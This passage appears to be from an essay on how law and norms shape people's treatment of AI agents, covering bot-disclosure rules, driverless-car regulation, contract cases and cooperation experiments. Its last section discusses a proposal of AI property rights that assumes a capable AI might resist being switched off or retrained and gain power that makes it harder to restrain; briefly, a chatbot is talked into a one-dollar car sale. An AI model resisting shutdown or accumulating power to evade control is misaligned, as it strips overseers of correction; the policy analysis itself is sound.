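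California's law is older and much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bars anyone from using a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive her about the content of a message and so bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The law dates from 2018, when the main worry was deception in commerce and politics, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The law doesn't seem to cover a bot that lets people assume it is human but tells them nothing false about the deal. A later bill would have closed that gap by requiring bots to identify themselves before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). That bill,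 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

Both laws protect people from machines. The European Commission wants people to make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and trust a system as much as it deserves, and its *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) adds the aim of reducing deception and manipulation. These aims don't address what a person might do to the machine's principal. For example, a driver who trusts a deferential car as much as it deserves knows that she can cut in front of it.

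Disclosure therefore reduces cooperation, by about ten percentage points when Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told people that the algorithm S++ was a bot. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the 2021 experiments give a rough idea of who loses when cooperation falls. Suppose a machine always cooperates in a single-round game, and disclosure lowers people's cooperation with it from 50% to 40%.

| Average points | Machine undisclosed | Machine disclosed |
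|---|---|---|
| The person | 85 | 88 |
| The machine's principal | 35 | 28 |
| Both together | 120 | 116 |

The principal loses 7 points, the people gain 3, and the joint loss is small. A company that disguised its machine would get its 7 points back partly at the expense of the people it deceived. (In a repeated game the deceived people might come out ahead too, since those who cooperated more with S++ also earned more.)

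Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues discuss whether people could consent to being deceived by machines that pass as human. They start with Google's Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and drew heavy criticism for passing as a person, with human-sounding "ums". A machine cannot ask each person for permission without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to accept a general policy beforehand, much as orchestras accept auditions behind a screen. The screen hides who is playing, which gets the orchestra better musicians and also makes the audition fairer to the players. Nobody needs to be fairer to a machine, though, and hiding what it is may conflict with people's dignity and autonomy. The researchers conclude that the people who deal with the machines must make the choice themselves, and that no company or designer can make it for them, however much the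 deception would improve cooperation.

That is a good case for disclosure even if the loss is the full ten points, and it may well be smaller. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people knew that GPT-5.2 was a chatbot, and once it could talk they cooperated with it at least as much as with each other. Article 50 does not prevent an agent from saying in the same message that it is an AI and that it will cooperate as long as its partner does.

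Under the guidelines, an AI agent that books, buys or negotiates must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission wrote this rule so that people can see who gave the agent authority and who is accountable, but it might also make people kinder to the agent. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people treated a machine much better when they knew that another participant would receive its earnings. Knowing that an agent acts for a company, such as an airline, may have a smaller effect.

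Telling people that they face a machine thus gives them the knowledge that the first premise of Deroy's argument requires, but telling them whose money is at stake weakens the second premise. Laboratory trials have measured the effects of each disclosure separately, but nobody seems to have measured how an Article 50 notice affects cooperation. Scientists still can, because the Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for research, including ones that test whether people can tell a machine from a human. A company could not use the exemption for product testing to withhold the notice from half of its real customers, because that exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

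### On the road

California's newest traffic rules govern the car's conduct. Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, police have been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) quotes the Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that it will then investigate and decide what the manufacturer must fix. If the manufacturer can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists further conditions, including 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles.

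As intended, these rules give manufacturers a reason to make their cars obey the law more reliably. But they don't restrain the drivers around those cars, and might even embolden them. A manufacturer could now receive a notice if its car crosses a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck, but is less likely to receive one if the car waits behind the truck. If manufacturers respond by making their cars more cautious, the first premise becomes truer.

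Most of the rules that restrain people predate self-driving cars. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to vehicles that have the right of way, even when nobody is at the wheel of those vehicles. The woman who said on TikTok that she goes first at stop signs, even when it is the Waymo's turn, was describing an ordinary traffic violation. But in the 2021 paper's opening example, the driver breaks no rule when she refuses to let a car in from a side road. The law leaves that to courtesy, which the experiments suggest people withhold from machines.

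A legislature can make a courtesy a legal duty, as German traffic regulations do where a lane ends. Drivers in the continuing lane must let vehicles from the other lane in, one at a time, so a driverless car gets its turn even if other drivers feel no goodwill towards it. Extending the rule to side roads would cover the example in the paper, but it would slow traffic on main roads that now flow freely.

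In theory, such a rule needs very little enforcement to deter a calculating driver. Suppose that taking the car's turn saves her five seconds, that her time is worth $20 an hour, and that the fine is $200. She gains about 2.8 cents, so a fine in one case out of 7,200 would cancel the gain. Driverless cars' cameras could supply the evidence. But most drivers ignore risks that small, and a company that reported every rude motorist to the police would be running a surveillance network on public streets. It might also lose some of those motorists as customers.

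Pedestrians are harder to regulate. Planners could penalise jaywalkers, as Millard-Ball suggested, but since 2023 police in California have been able to stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. A car that is certain to brake arguably removes that danger, so more dependable cars would give police weaker grounds for stopping the people who take advantage of them.

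Some people deliberately obstruct driverless cars. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car did not move because it would not drive at them. The third premise clearly held in this case, since a passenger suffered the consequences. General rules against blocking traffic and harassing people already cover this. A special offence of obstructing a driverless car would mainly add publicity, which could deter some people and give others the idea.

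Traffic law addresses the second premise by penalizing people who exploit driverless cars. Cooper and colleagues tested penalties that the car imposed in a driving game, but no study seems to have compared how often people push past driverless cars before and after a change in the law or its enforcement. Waymo's logs would make this comparison fairly easy.

### When a bargain with a machine stands

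In December 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer did not hand over the car, and no court had to decide whether it should have. In such cases, contract law determines who bears the loss. It also affects the second premise, because people gain nothing from exploiting a machine if they must return what they won.

In the Singapore case *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers from a website that listed them at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The site confirmed the orders automatically, but the courts held in 2004, and again on appeal in 2005, that there was no contract because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

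In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, no human was involved at the moment of sale. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program could not find enough orders to work out a market price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied the order book, the exchange began to force the sale of some customers' holdings, and B2C2's program sold ether to those customers at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

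The court had to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, although nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through. The majority held that programs of this kind do only what their programmer has told them to do, so what mattered was the programmer's knowledge. The question was therefore whether he had written in the price knowing that only somebody who was mistaken would ever accept it, and intending to profit from that. The court found that he had not, and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He thought the legal test should be what a trader who saw the prices would have known, and that any such trader would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

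The majority's test suits a fixed program better than a language model. It looks for a programmer's state of mind, but nobody at the company that runs a bargaining agent may have foreseen what the agent would offer, so the search could turn up nothing. When a person exploits a machine, it is that person's knowledge that matters, and the printer case is the closer guide. For example, the man who was offered a Tahoe for one dollar could hardly claim he thought the dealer meant to sell it at that price.

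*Moffatt v Air Canada* concerns an honest customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information that he had reasonably relied on. It did not enforce a contract. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The decision gives companies a reason to check what their chatbots tell people, but it does not give people permission to trick chatbots.

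In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. One of its optional provisions is meant to separate honest customers from exploiters. Under it, a person cannot rely on an automated system's action if the system's owner could not reasonably have expected it and the person knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. Moffatt would keep his money under this rule, and the dealer would not have to give up the Tahoe. However, a model law is not binding until a legislature enacts it.

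Neither this rule nor the law of mistake would have helped the shop in Anthropic's office much. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, agreed to give a customer free chips and did not mistype the price, and its owners knew by then that it often agreed to such prices. Contract law lets people keep what an easily persuaded seller gives them. The newsroom's shop is different because forged documents led it to give its goods away, and a seller can normally undo a sale obtained by fraud.

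Even where the law is on the company's side, the threat of having to give the gain back is weak when asking costs almost nothing. Take a customer who spends ten cents' worth of effort to ask for a $5 discount that the agent always grants, and let *v* be the chance that the company later undoes the sale. She still gains by asking if

5(1 − *v*) > 0.10, which means *v* < 0.98.

Contract law can protect a principal against the loss of a Tahoe or several thousand bitcoins, but no company will try to recover 98% of its five-dollar discounts. Preventing small losses requires a better AI shopkeeper. The cases also don't show how much the rules change people's behaviour beforehand, and there seems to be no experiment testing whether people bargain less ruthlessly with an AI agent when they know that its owner can undo the deal.

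### What people think is expected of them

Most people who return a stranger's trust are following a norm, a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, rather than thinking about the courts. They may be unsure whether that norm covers machines.

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi et al., 2023) describes five studies in which 7,917 people took part in a miniature society with four roles. Beneficiaries needed help, helpers could give it, punishers could penalise helpers who refused, and trustors decided how far to trust the others after seeing what they had done. In some versions, machines took one of the roles. Helping or punishing as the norm required earned people trust, and the gain was different when a machine was involved. The size of the gain correlated with how widely trustors thought others shared the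 norm.

That link could run in either direction, so the researchers also told some trustors how much agreement there really was about helping. This tended to reduce the difference between how they treated machines and how they treated the people who dealt with machines, but only under certain conditions. The experiment is the nearest thing to a trial of a norms policy, but it measured trust in those who followed the norm, not whether people would resist the chance to take 100 points instead of 70.

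By contrast, telling people that they would do better to treat S++ as if it were human had no visible effect. That message appealed to self-interest, whereas the one about consensus appealed to what other people think is right. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that appealing to consensus works better, but researchers could easily test both messages in the same game.

A truthful campaign also could not tell Americans that most people return a machine's trust, because two thirds of the second players in the 2021 Trust game did not. It might still be able to report that most people think one should return it.

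People in Japan returned an AI's trust more often than Americans did, so the American result is not a fixed fact about human beings. This does not show that education would help, because the study compared two countries that differ in many ways and did not measure what anybody had learned at school. If the difference arose because more people in Japan believe robots can have emotions, a school could reproduce the result only by teaching as fact something that nobody knows to be true. It would be more honest to explain that somebody usually pays for the machine's losses, and the experiment on who receives the money suggests that this might help. To find out whether lessons work, researchers would have to give them to randomly chosen classes and have pupils in all the classes play Trust with an AI a few months later.

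Under European law as amended in July, companies must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. This duty does not extend to people who merely encounter those systems, such as someone driving next to a self-driving car. The recitals of the amending regulation, which explain its purpose, mention frameworks for citizens and for primary and secondary schools, so a government could add a lesson on how to treat machines, though the regulation does not require one.

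### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In the 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a far more radical change. They would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. Their case is based on human safety and does not depend on AI systems having feelings.

Salib and Goldstein start from machines that are not benevolent. They suppose that a future AI system is as capable as a person and has goals that people do not share. People might try to switch it off or retrain it, and it might try to stop them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one the law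 gives some animals, would change little. Economic rights would let the two sides make small trades repeatedly. Each side would then lose future gains by attacking, as in a repeated game.

The same rights would change the Trust game. Suppose that a machine whose trust somebody abused could sue for the 70 points it should have received, and would win with probability *s*. The person would keep 100 − 70*s* on average, so returning the trust would pay if

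100 − 70*s* < 70, which means *s* > 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

The machine could then stay kind, and a selfish person would still have a reason to treat it fairly. The proposal undermines the second premise of Deroy's argument by making exploitation unprofitable. It takes the fourth as given, because it doesn't rely on anyone's good disposition.

One objection is that the benefits of trade may not last. With *T* at 100, as in the 2021 experiments, cooperation needed only a 43% chance of another round. If one side could gain 1,000 by striking first, the requirement would rise to 930/970, or about 96%. A system that could take what it wanted, and do most human work more cheaply itself, might have little reason to protect the trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge limits to what rights can achieve. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the gain may still be smaller than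 what the stronger party could get by force.

Owning property would also give an AI system power. It could buy computing capacity, hire people and pay lawyers, which would make it harder to restrain if its goals turned out to be bad. Mustafa Suleyman worries that an AI that believes it is entitled to rights may be impossible to control. This worry applies especially to property rights, because they would let the AI have its own money.

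Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised a different problem in *Of, for, and by the people*, a 2017 article about legal personhood for machines in general. People could use a machine that is a legal person to avoid liability, by letting it take on obligations it cannot meet and then blaming it when somebody sues. The suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions shows how tempting this would be. If the chatbot had been a legal person with no money, and liable in the airline's place, Moffatt would have recovered nothing.

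Nobody has tried the proposal, even in a laboratory. The closest experiment let supposed machines reward and fine people. For today's agents, somebody already holds these rights. A shop owner can sue a customer who defrauds the shop's AI agent, and Waymo can sue a man who smashes one of its cars. Giving Claudius the right to sue would add little to what Anthropic can already do. The proposal matters for systems that pursue goals of their own and have no principal whose losses the law would recognise.
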